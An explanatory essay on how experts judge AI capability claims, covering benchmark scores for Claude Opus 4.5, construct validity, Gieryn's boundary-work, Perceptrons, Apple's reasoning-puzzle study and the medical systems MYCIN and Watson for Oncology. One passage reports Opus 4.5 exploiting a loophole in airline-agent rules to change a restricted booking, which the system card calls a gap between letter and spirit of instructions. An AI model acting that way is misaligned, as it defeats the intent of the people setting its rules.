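# How experts separate credible from inflated claims about AI capabilities

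## What people dispute when they dispute an AI capability

A capability claim is a statement that an AI system can do a certain kind of task, under conditions the speaker may not spell out. Researchers and companies have made such claims, some of them inflated, since the 1950s. Critics have disputed them for just as long, and their doubts have sometimes turned out to be wrong.

Telling credible capability claims from inflated ones matters in practice. Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the EU's main AI law, lists benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) among the indicators for deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers of models in that class carry heavier duties. Few of the people who act on a capability claim can test it themselves. Regulators, buyers and journalists rely on credibility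 signals, which are visible signs, such as peer review or a benchmark score, that people use to judge whether a claim is true. Experts do the same outside their own specialty.

### The parts of a claim

People who dispute a claim like "The model can do a junior analyst's job" may be arguing about five separate things: which system did the work, what the task was, what the conditions were, whom the system was compared with, and how far the result applies beyond the test. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model that the company Anthropic released in November 2025, is a useful example. Newer models have overtaken it, but its launch announcement and system card (the long technical document that accompanies a model) together show how much a reported score depends on the test settings.

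The first point of dispute is which system a claim describes. WebArena is a benchmark of chores on mock websites, such as a shop and a discussion forum. Anthropic reported a score of 65.3% for Opus 4.5 as a single agent with general instructions. A setup that joined Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to other software reached 68.0% by combining several agents and giving them instructions for each website. A headline about what "Claude" can do might use either figure, though they describe different systems.

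People can also dispute what counts as completing a task. One section of τ2-bench, a customer-service benchmark, puts the model in the role of an airline agent whose rules forbid changes to basic economy bookings. Opus 4.5 noticed that the rules did allow a change of cabin, so it upgraded the customer and then changed the flight. The graders had expected a refusal, so they marked this as a failure. Anthropic called the maneuver "insightful (and legitimate)" in its launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, but in the system card it described the same behavior as a gap between the letter and the spirit of instructions. After Anthropic corrected errors in the setup and grading of the airline tasks, the model's score on them rose from 70.1% to 87.8%.

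People also dispute the conditions under which a model was tested. If one success in four tries is enough, the WebArena score rises from 65.3% to 72.4%. On the 2025 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, the model scored 92.77% without tools and 100% when it could run Python code. Anthropic cautioned that contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, may have inflated the result. Human help is another condition. For τ2-bench, Anthropic added a passage to the prompt that steered the model away from its known failure modes. Cost matters too, since a developer can pay for more attempts or longer reasoning. Results can also depend on who runs the test. On FinanceAgent, a set of tasks for an entry-level financial analyst, the outside firm Vals AI measured 55.2%, while Anthropic got 61.07% with what it described as the same settings.

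The baseline is the simpler method or human performance against which people measure a system. Anthropic gives applicants for performance-engineering jobs a two-hour take-home exam, and it announced that Opus 4.5 had scored higher than any human candidate. A footnote explains that this result came from a method that pools several tries and selects among them, and that without the time limit, working inside Claude Code, the model matched the best human candidate. Both results are impressive, and Anthropic was open about skills the exam leaves out, such as collaboration and communication. But scoring higher than every candidate is a different claim from matching the best one with unlimited time, and only the first appeared in the main text.

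### From a score to "graduate-level reasoning"

The fifth part, the step from a result to a general ability, causes the most trouble. In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, a talk from shortly after the Opus 4.5 launch, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel picked out a score of 87% that Anthropic's results table labeled graduate-level reasoning. The score is for GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a test of 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Other developers use the same label for this test.

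The model's score of 86.95%, averaged over five runs, covers only the 198 questions in GPQA's "Diamond" subset, not the other 250. It amounts to about 172 correct answers. The subset includes a question only if both experts who checked it answered correctly and most non-experts did not. This makes any comparison with human experts awkward, because questions that a checking expert got wrong were excluded. The small number of questions also makes the score imprecise. If we treat the 198 as a random sample of questions of this type, sampling error alone is as much as five percentage points either way, and repeating the same questions five times does little to reduce it.

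The score supports some claims better than others. The claims below run from narrow to broad, and the middle three are based on examples from Salaudeen and colleagues.

| Statement about the model | What it needs beyond the score |
|---|---|
| It got about 87% on GPQA Diamond | Only an honest and competent test run |
| It can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | The 198 questions cover those fields fairly, and the model does as well on questions it has never met |
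| It can answer graduate-level science questions | It does as well with no answer options to choose from |
| It would do well in a PhD qualifying exam | Someone has shown that GPQA scores predict exam results |
| It has graduate-level reasoning | The test measures reasoning, and enough of what people mean by it |

The score supports the second statement fairly well. Salaudeen and colleagues credit GPQA with expert-written questions and a format that resembles real academic tests, but they note that its choice of topics may skew toward some subfields and that nobody had compared its results with those of other multiple-choice science tests. Collecting the data would show whether the scores predict exam results. If they do, people can use them for that purpose even while they disagree about what GPQA measures.

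"Graduate-level reasoning," by contrast, is what psychologists call a construct, an ability they can't observe directly and have to infer from performance on chosen tasks. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. To show it for GPQA, evaluators would need evidence that scores rise and fall with scores on other reasoning tests and don't simply track something else, such as memorized facts. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, the psychologists who introduced the idea in 1955, wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The same 87% can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, reduces this to asking what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026)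 finds that construct validity still gets limited attention in AI evaluation, and surveys of benchmark quality reach similar conclusions.

People also dispute what makes a test of an AI capability valid. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts. Denny Borsboom holds that a test of reasoning is valid only if reasoning exists inside the system and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane ask whether the evidence supports each interpretation and use of a score. Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from a web of expected relations to tasks and other abilities (the "nomological network" of the title), and that a test is valid when its scores fit that web. Freiesleben prefers the last account for language models. Researchers who look inside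 these models have so far isolated mainly narrow mechanisms, which makes Borsboom's condition hard to meet, whereas running a model on many more tests is easy.

Some of the dispute over whether models "really" reason may stem from this choice. A critic who applies Borsboom's standard can accept every score and still deny that the model reasons. A developer who means only that the model performs like a good reasoner will wonder what further evidence the critic could want. Freiesleben also explains that the word is misleading because people understand "reasoning" as they would for a person, and assume that related abilities are present too. Those abilities tend to occur together in people, but they may be related differently in language models.

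Reuel judged the jump from GPQA to graduate-level reasoning far too broad, since the test is multiple choice, covers three fields and need not involve reasoning. That is a fair objection to the inference, but it does not show that the model lacks the ability. Going from "this test doesn't establish it" to "the model can't do it" is an equally large inference. A denial has the same five parts as a claim and needs the same scrutiny. The programmer Simon Willison, writing about the same launch, wanted to see a prompt that failed on the previous model and works on the new one, which would excite him more than a few points on GPQA Diamond. Such examples require less inference, though a developer who chooses them can choose flattering ones.

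### The search for a general rule

Philosophers call the search for a rule that separates science from its imitations the problem of demarcation. Such a rule would make AI announcements easier to assess, but many notorious pseudosciences pass the most famous test, Karl Popper's falsifiability criterion. Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation could refute it, and astrology and homeopathy both make falsifiable predictions, as WOSU (2017) noted. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudoscience and the Demarcation Problem*, most specialists now agree that Popper's criterion does not work.

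Larry Laudan went further in 1983. He argued that the things people call scientific are too varied for any single test to pick out all of them and nothing else, and that philosophers should stop looking for one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Science and Pseudo-Science* calls Laudan's paper a "death certificate," and work on the problem waned for a while but has since revived. Some philosophers now want to clarify the concept without a strict definition, and others think a definition can work if each discipline adds its own criteria. Hansson (2025), who wrote the encyclopedia entry, observes that people agree far more about particular cases than about general criteria.

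Popper's idea still has a more modest use, which is to ask people who make a claim what result they would count against it. "The model will get at least 80% on new questions of the same type" could be proved wrong by a test next week. But someone who claims that "the model shows graduate-level reasoning" can dismiss almost any failure by saying that the test measured something else. The same problem arises when a critic says that a model lacks "true understanding" without naming any performance that would change the verdict. Answering the question shows only that a claim is testable, not that it is true.

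### Boundary-work

The sociologist Thomas Gieryn studied how scientists themselves distinguish science from non-science, rather than the philosophers' question of where the line belongs. In public, scientists often attribute selected qualities to science to distinguish it from a rival activity, and in doing so win or defend authority, money and independence. Gieryn (1983) named this practice boundary-work in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*.

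Gieryn's first case is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in London in the second half of the nineteenth century, when British scientists had few jobs and little funding. Tyndall competed for public respect with both the church and engineers. Against the church, he presented science as practical and empirical. Scientists tested theories against facts, while religion offered comfort and poetry. In the 1870s he backed a proposal to make one hospital the object of national prayer and compare its death rates before and after, though nobody ever ran the experiment. Against engineers and mechanics, who had built steam engines and telegraphs with little help from professors, he presented science as theoretical and pure. He said that brewers knew from experience which conditions made good beer, but not why, and that asking a scientist for practical results was like asking for the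 practical value of the *Iliad*. Gieryn does not accuse him of dishonesty. Science is both practical and pure, and Tyndall stressed whichever side helped him against each opponent.

The second case is closer to a modern dispute over AI, because both sides claimed to be doing science. Phrenologists held that the brain consists of separate organs, one for each mental faculty, and that the bumps on a skull show how strong each faculty is. In early nineteenth-century Edinburgh, George Combe led the defence of phrenology against the anatomists of the medical school and the philosopher William Hamilton. They disagreed partly about evidence. Combe held that the cerebellum governs sexual activity and is larger in men than in women, but Hamilton ran experiments and found the opposite. Combe replied that Hamilton's measurements were irrelevant because phrenology was an "estimative" science, not an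 exact one.

Hamilton and Combe also disputed who had the right to judge phrenology. Hamilton challenged Combe to name one practicing anatomist who would stake a reputation on it. Combe answered that the experts had already made up their minds, told his audiences to observe nature for themselves, and compared himself to Galileo. The anatomists won. Edinburgh University refused Combe its chair of logic, the School of Arts kept phrenologists out of its lecture halls, and the British Association for the Advancement of Science would not let him form a section. Meanwhile, physiologists adopted some of phrenology's ideas without admitting Combe to the profession.

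Gieryn's third case concerns independence. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration, worried that American research was strengthening the Soviet military, began to restrict what scientists could publish. In August 1982 the Defense Department blocked about 150 of the 626 papers at an optical engineering conference. A National Academy of Sciences panel responded a month later with a report that favored leaving university research alone. The panel argued that such research produces basic knowledge, not instructions for building hardware, and so had contributed very little to Soviet strength. The panel also wrote that America's technological lead rests on this research, which deserved more money. Both positions can be true, since basic knowledge turns into products over time. Gieryn was interested in how the panel distinguished sharply between basic and applied science when it argued against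 controls, but blurred that distinction when it argued for funding.

Calling a claim "hype" is boundary-work of this kind, and so is calling a critic "not technical." Each label marks a person as not worth listening to, much as "pseudo" and "amateur" did when Gieryn's scientists used them. *Towards a Socioeconomics of Hype* (2026) gives an example from interviews with 37 entrepreneurs, engineers, technologists and investors who work with AI in New York. They distinguished their work from that of San Francisco's "hype-beasts," though they drew on the same visions of AI's transformative potential and profited from them. The study covers one city and did not test whether either group's products work, but it shows that a person who complains about hype may have a stake in it.

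The labels can still be accurate. Some claims are hype, and Hamilton had a point when he said that an untrained public could not follow the finer arguments about brain anatomy. Someone's lack of training is a reason to discount their opinion on how a model learns, but not to ignore a test they ran that anyone can repeat.

### When the test itself is in dispute

Repeating a test often settles a dispute, but the British sociologist Harry Collins studied a case in which it did not. In 1969 the American physicist Joseph Weber announced that he had detected gravitational waves with large aluminum cylinders, which should vibrate when a wave passes. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. Their results counted against Weber only if their detectors worked, and the obvious way to check a detector was to see whether it picked up gravitational waves when they were present. But the physicists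 disagreed about whether there were any waves strong enough for these detectors to pick up. Collins called this circular problem the experimenters' regress. People judge whether a replication was competent by its result, but they disagree about what the right result is.

Disputes about AI capabilities have the same circular problem. An outside group finds that a model fails at some task, and the developer answers that the group wrote poor prompts or allowed too little computing time. Another group reports success, and skeptics suspect contamination. The FinanceAgent scores of 55% and 61% are a mild example, since a reader can't tell from the scores alone which run was the better test. The problem eases when people can check the output without trusting the test, as with a program that either runs or crashes.

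Even a flawless test leaves open how closely it resembles real use. In *The Golem at Large*, a book of case studies in technology, Collins and Pinch argue that most tests only simulate how people will later use a thing, so judging the outcome means judging how similar the test is to the use. UNC Charlotte's *The Naked Launch*, a set of course notes on the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, quotes their warning that "things appear similar or different depending on the context of use." GPQA closely resembles a science exam but hardly resembles a year of laboratory research. The score can't settle how similar a test is to a use, and two competent people can disagree about it.

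Disputes nevertheless reach what Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, call closure, the point at which a community stops treating a question as open. Physicists had reached closure on Weber's results by the mid-1970s, although Weber never accepted it. To explain how closure happens, Pinch and Bijker follow the sociologist David Bloor's rule of explaining true and false beliefs in the same way. A sociologist should not say that physicists accepted X-rays because X-rays exist, and then cite ambition or wishful thinking only for N-rays, a nonexistent form of radiation that French physicists reported in 1903.

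Bloor's rule helps historians by forbidding the lazy explanation that the winners won because they were right. It also creates the main difficulty in judging capability claims. The concepts of boundary-work and closure are designed to explain who gets believed without considering who is right. Galileo and Combe both told the public that established experts were refusing to look, and an account of prestige, interests and institutions could treat the two men alike. Telling them apart requires going back to the evidence, such as Hamilton's experiments on the cerebellum and Combe's reply.

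## Claims that AI cannot do something: perceptrons in 1969, reasoning models in 2025

Claims that a machine cannot do something need the same check against the evidence as claims that it can. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of MIT published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of an early kind of neural network, and many people took it as proof that the whole approach was a dead end. In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported that language models built for reasoning failed completely once simple puzzles grew large enough, and newspapers covered this as a warning about AI reasoning in general. Both groups had found real failures. The problem was generalizing from a particular system's failure at a particular task to a much broader claim.

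### Rosenblatt's machine

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, designed the perceptron in the late 1950s to learn from examples instead of following a program. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes the first one, the Mark 1, which filled a room. It had 400 light sensors, 512 association units and eight response units. Each association unit took signals through fixed connections from up to 40 sensors, chosen mostly at random. The machine learned only by using small motors to adjust the strength, or weight, of each connection from the association units to the response units.

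A response unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection and adds up the results. It outputs 1 if the total reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. To train it, someone shows the machine an image and compares the output with the right answer. If the unit gave 0 and should have given 1, the weights of all the active connections go up a little, and in the opposite case they go down. Rosenblatt proved that if some setting of the weights classifies all the images correctly, this procedure will find one in a finite number of steps. Minsky didn't believe this at first, but later said he greatly admired Rosenblatt for guessing it. The theorem doesn't cover problems for which no such setting exists.

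The publicity started before the Mark 1 was finished. In July 1958 the Office of Naval Research, which was paying for the project, presented it to the press in Washington. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence." In the demonstration, a perceptron simulated on an IBM computer learned to tell whether a square was on the left or the right and got 97 out of 100 correct. A perceptron of this kind compared images by how much they overlapped on its sensors, so it could not have told squares from triangles of about the same size in random positions.

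Rosenblatt later compared the reporters to "a pack of happy bloodhounds." That was a little unfair, since the *Times* had attributed several of the predictions to Rosenblatt, who also wrote in 1959 that the machine could have original ideas. His technical writing was far more careful. His 1962 book lists fifteen open problems, and Olazaran uses it to argue against the common story that Rosenblatt exaggerated and was deservedly punished.

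### Why one layer cannot compute exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is a function that gives 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a response unit receives the two inputs directly, with weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ. It would have to meet four conditions:

- Both inputs off, so the output is 0: 0 < θ
- Only the first on, so the output is 1: w₁ ≥ θ
- Only the second on, so the output is 1: w₂ ≥ θ
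- Both on, so the output is 0: w₁ + w₂ < θ

Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. The first line makes θ positive, so 2θ is larger than θ, and so is w₁ + w₂. But the last line requires w₁ + w₂ to be smaller than θ. No weights satisfy all four conditions, so no amount of training can find them.

Adding one "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output removes the limit. The hidden unit has a weight of 1 from each input and a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are on. Its connection to the output unit has a weight of −2. The output unit also receives each input directly, with a weight of 1, and has a threshold of 0.5.

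| Inputs | Hidden unit | Total at the output unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 | 0 |

### What Minsky and Papert proved

J. K. Hawkins explained this limit, and the remedy of extra layers, in a 1961 review article, though people often credit Minsky and Papert with discovering it. Rosenblatt's machine can also overcome the limit if one of its association units happens to be connected to both inputs, because that unit can serve as the hidden unit.

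Minsky and Papert asked the harder question of what a perceptron can do if each association unit sees only a small part of the image. They thought this restriction was essential, because if one unit can see everything, the machine is no longer combining simple local information and the difficult part of the problem has moved inside that unit. They then proved that some simple-sounding tasks can't be done under the restriction. To compute parity, which means deciding whether the number of lit points is odd, at least one association unit has to see every point. For two points, parity is the same as exclusive-or. For connectedness, which means deciding whether the lit points form a single piece, the number of points a unit has to see grows without limit as the image gets larger.

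Minsky and Papert also proved that a perceptron cannot reliably tell whether a figure is connected if each of its units covers only a small circle of the image. The proof works much like the four inequalities. They drew a long figure in two pieces. A change at the left end joins the pieces, and so does a different change at the right end, but making both changes leaves the figure in two pieces. No unit covers both ends, so each change adds its own fixed amount to the total. To classify the joined figures correctly, either amount alone must be enough to reach the threshold. Both together raise the total further, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the two-piece figure as connected.

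Nobody has overturned these proofs, but people disagreed about how much they mattered. Minsky and Papert compared perceptrons with ordinary computers, which can handle both tasks with a short program and very little memory. David Block, a mathematician who had worked with Rosenblatt, replied in 1970 that people can't do the tasks at a glance either. For example, nobody can tell at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. Since Rosenblatt was trying to approximate human perception, the perceptron's failure was hardly embarrassing. Block also complained that the book treated the simplest perceptron as the finished design, when researchers saw it as a first step toward networks with several layers.

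Minsky and Papert had no theorem for networks with several layers of adjustable connections. They presented their view as a conjecture, writing of "our intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile." They called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important research problem, and allowed that someone might discover a powerful learning theorem.

### How the conjecture became a verdict

The conjecture was reasonable at the time. Researchers knew that extra layers would make a network more powerful, but they didn't know how to train a network that had them. When a network with hidden units gives a wrong answer, the trainer can't see from the output which hidden unit to correct. Hawkins pointed out in 1961 that nobody had a general method, and Rosenblatt included the problem in his 1962 list.

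Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford tried for years to train layered neural nets and "never succeeded," Widrow told Olazaran, except with networks whose second layer was fixed. By the mid-1960s Widrow had switched to antennas and signal filters, where the group's learning rule worked very well. A team at the Stanford Research Institute had the same trouble with its own machine, and its funding was running out. It hired one of Minsky's students and switched to robotics and symbolic AI, in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols.

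Minsky and Papert wanted to stop money from going to bigger perceptrons, and Papert later admitted to "some hostility" behind the work. But Rosenblatt was already short of funds when their book came out, so it did not destroy a thriving field. The Office of Naval Research gave grants of around $40,000 to $50,000, while ARPA, the defense agency that backed symbolic AI, could spend millions. Marvin Denicoff of the naval office told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before the book was published. Rosenblatt died in a sailing accident in 1971, and few people remained to press Block's objections.

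Olazaran concludes that the belief that Minsky and Papert had shown neural networks to be hopeless resulted from the closure of the controversy rather than causing it. In a later article, Olazaran attributes this "official" reading to the rise of symbolic AI, with its own funding and authority. This seems to explain how people came to read the book that way, since the book contains no such proof. It explains less about why researchers left the field. Widrow and the Stanford Research Institute team had a good technical reason to leave because they couldn't train the networks they needed, although they had no proof that nobody ever would.

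In the 1980s researchers reopened the question with back-propagation, a method for training hidden units that generalizes a rule Widrow and Marcian Hoff had published in 1960. The older rule measures how far a unit's total is from the target and corrects the weights in proportion. To extend it to hidden units, researchers replaced the abrupt threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. They could then work backward from the error at the output and calculate how much each hidden weight had contributed to it. Back-propagation has no guarantee like Rosenblatt's and can fail to find a solution that exists. But it worked well in practice, which showed that the conjecture in *Perceptrons* was wrong, although the book's proofs were correct. Developers still use back-propagation to train language models.

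### Apple's puzzles

Reasoning models are language models that write out long working before they answer. They score well on mathematics tests, but contamination may account for some of their success. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, therefore used four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

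Shojaee and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without reasoning, as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. The main models made 25 attempts at every puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens (pieces of words) for each attempt, and a simulator checked each move. The ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better on easy puzzles. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to almost zero on the hardest. As puzzles approached that level of difficulty, the reasoning models wrote less working, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution method for two of the puzzles didn't help. The researchers concluded that these models do not develop general problem-solving abilities for planning tasks and may be running into "fundamental barriers."

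### Did the models run out of room?

Lawsen (2025) replied the same month in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that the AI model Claude Opus mostly wrote. The main objection was that some correct answers were too long to fit. To move a tower of N disks, you move the top N − 1 out of the way, then move the largest disk, then put the others back on top. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N disks take 2^N − 1 moves. Each move takes about 10 tokens to write.

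| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Fits in 64,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | Yes |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes, with less room for working |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

A model cannot write out a 13-disk solution within this limit, however well it reasons. But the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, where the answer takes up less than a twentieth of the available space. Lawsen's first version had put the limit at six or seven disks, which would have explained the failures. That estimate was based on the assumption that models write out the full list of moves again at every step, and commenters pointed out that they don't. In the corrected version, Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models cut their answers short on purpose.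 Some had written that they were stopping to avoid making the answer too long.

Stopping early to save space can't be the whole explanation, because that would leave an incomplete list of moves rather than a wrong move. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the towers of more than 12 disks and reported where the first mistake came. With eight disks, it came at around move 40 of 255.

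Still, scores can collapse suddenly even if reasoning doesn't, because a single mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If a model got 99.73% of its moves right, with each mistake independent of the others, it would solve the eight-disk puzzle half the time and the ten-disk puzzle 6% of the time. With 12 disks, its chances would be below one in 60,000. The models' actual mistakes were less regular. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks but got past move 100 with ten, and DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when the researchers removed the randomness from its output. The models clearly had trouble carrying out a long procedure exactly. It is hard to say how much worse they were than people, because the study compared models only with one another.

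Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution. They nearly always got it right, though there were too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning. That is a fair point, but the solution method is just as familiar, so a model that makes a mistake while listing the moves may still have worked out what to do. Writing the program tests whether a model knows the method, while listing the moves tests whether it can follow the method without mistakes. People call both abilities "reasoning," and much of the argument was about which one the word should mean.

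### The impossible river crossings

The River Crossing results had a worse problem, because the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The first version of the Apple paper included such puzzles and counted every attempt at them as a failure. The revised version leaves them out, but it attributes the change to a shift in "puzzle dynamics" and doesn't plainly say that they were impossible. Shojaee and colleagues argued that their finding still held, since the models mostly failed from three pairs upward, and the three-pair puzzle takes only 11 moves to solve.

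Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten attempts at each size. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer no longer mattered. The model still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks on and often moving the same disks back and forth.

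The results for River Crossing were very different. Using only solvable puzzles, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini had little difficulty with three pairs and a two-person boat, the size at which the models Apple tested had mostly failed. It also solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a four-person boat, but these have a simple solution in which every pair stays together, two pairs cross, one returns, and the process repeats. For 100 pairs, this takes 197 crossings and never breaks a rule. The hardest puzzles had four or five pairs and a three-person boat, which leave very few workable moves.

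The Tower of Hanoi finding held up on a different model and without the length problem, while the River Crossing finding mostly did not. The broad conclusion about general reasoning was weak from the start, because the puzzles were, as Shojaee and colleagues wrote, "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks." All these results come from models of early to mid-2025. Developers have since released much stronger ones, so the eight-disk limit doesn't show what current systems can do.

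### Underclaiming

Researchers tend to keep citing old failures after newer systems have improved on them. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) used "underclaiming" to mean research claims that make the best current systems sound much less capable than they are. In one example, two researchers in 2017 altered the passages in reading tests in ways that fooled models but not people, and the best model's score fell from 81 to 39. By 2019 a newer model scored 69 on the same altered passages, yet a prominent 2020 paper cited the old result as a fact about "current deep learning systems."

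Part of the cause is that published research lags behind new models. Bowman looked at ten papers analyzing language models from a 2021 conference, and none of them studied a model released after summer 2019. The sample is small, and a check of a later conference found a somewhat shorter lag. Still, anyone who reads the latest successes alongside the latest published failures may be comparing two generations of models without realizing it.

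Other cases look more like what happened to *Perceptrons*. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Bowman accepts this if "meaning" is the relation between language and the world outside it. On that definition, the argument does not show how well a system can translate or answer questions, but later papers cited it as if it did. Bowman also warns about tests that consist only of questions a particular model got wrong, because that model will score zero on them however good it is.

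Bowman thinks understating what AI can do often backfires, even though it might discourage reckless use. A company that can see its software working has little reason to trust critics who say the software understands nothing, and may then ignore the same critics when they correctly warn that it is biased. Underclaiming also makes it harder to prepare for more capable systems. Bowman considers hype a real problem too, probably at its worst in company publicity and the media.

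Bowman's remedy is that anyone reporting a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether someone designed the test to trick it or a similar model. There is no matching rule for successes, because developers try to carry those over to the next model and to fix the failures. Apple's researchers named the models they tested, which were recent at the time, though their title is about thinking in general. The rule would have helped less in 1969, because Minsky and Papert were clear about which machine they had studied, and it was mostly the people citing them who left that out.

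## Medical AI: blinded trials, outside validation and leaked documents

Researchers can test medical AI with methods that medicine developed for testing treatments. They can hide from the judges which advice came from a machine, or randomly assign patients to care with or without the AI. They can also check the software's predictions against what happened to patients whose data the developer never saw. But companies can sell a system before anyone runs these tests, and a system that does well in them may still go unused. IBM sold hospitals a cancer adviser with no independent study supporting it, while a program from the 1970s passed a careful blinded test but never went into routine use.

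### MYCIN and its anonymous judges

Stanford researchers built MYCIN, a symbolic program, to advise doctors on antibiotics. It asked questions about a patient and applied rules from specialists. Testing it was difficult because specialists often disagree about the right drug. An early test on blood infections had this problem and was also unblinded, so the judges' opinions of computers may have affected their ratings.

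Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) designed a better test in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*. A doctor who didn't know how the program handled meningitis, an infection around the brain, picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN and eight people at Stanford (five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student) prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, which stopped where treatment began. Including the treatment each patient had actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions, presented in random order and a standard format, without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer program.

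| Prescriber | Share of 80 ratings that were "acceptable" | Cases, out of ten, in which the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 1 |
| Treatment the patients received | 57.5% | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists, average | 55.5% | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 |

MYCIN's score of 65% would look poor without the human scores for comparison. In one case, no prescriber could have satisfied all eight judges, because four chose penicillin, as MYCIN did, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and rated penicillin alone unacceptable.

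Yu and colleagues acknowledged that ten cases is a small number. MYCIN finished only two ratings ahead of the best specialist. The statistical test showed that the ten prescribers differed, but the student and the resident could account for most of that difference, so the test doesn't show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. The study does support the claim that MYCIN did about as well as the specialists on difficult written cases of meningitis.

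Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine care, and the study had not tested most of what adoption depends on. Yu and colleagues listed as open questions whether doctors would accept the program, whether it would improve care, what it would cost and what the legal implications were. Using it also took work, as the 1978 *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* shows: the user types in answers to the program's questions. The evaluation started from finished summaries, so it couldn't show whether busy doctors would take the time to enter the information.

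### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, and IBM then used the name for a range of medical products. Doctors entered a patient's details into Watson for Oncology, and it listed cancer treatments in green, orange or red. An IBM sales representative said it could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care. Deborah DiSanzo, who ran IBM's health division, said the sheer amount of data removed any bias. IBM also publicized studies in which Watson's recommendations agreed with those of a panel of specialists in Bangalore in 96% of lung cancer cases, 93% of rectal cancer cases and 81% of colon cancer cases.

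Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* is a reprint of a September 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT. Its reporters interviewed dozens of doctors, IBM executives and AI experts, and sat in on a training session. They found that Watson's recommendations came entirely from a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering, who told the system which treatments to prefer. Watson searched the medical literature for papers to display beside its advice, but it didn't base the advice on them or learn from whether patients lived or died. Some customers had misunderstood this, including a doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida who told patients that they were getting "a worldwide consultation."

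Watson will therefore tend to agree with doctors who follow the same guidelines as Sloan Kettering, and to disagree with those who don't. In an unpublished Danish study, local doctors agreed with it in only about 33% of cases, and the hospital dropped the project. Agreement rates don't measure whose advice was better for patients. An agreement study also can't rate a program above a doctor, as MYCIN's judges could. At the time of STAT's investigation, the only studies of Watson for Oncology were conference abstracts, and all but one came from a paying customer or had IBM staff among the authors.

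Andrew Norden, a former deputy health chief at IBM, rejected the idea that the company should have run a clinical trial first, and asked whether anyone had ever run a randomized trial of parachutes. The comparison is weak because the benefit of a parachute is obvious, while cancer specialists disagree about many treatments, and it can take a large trial to show which works better.

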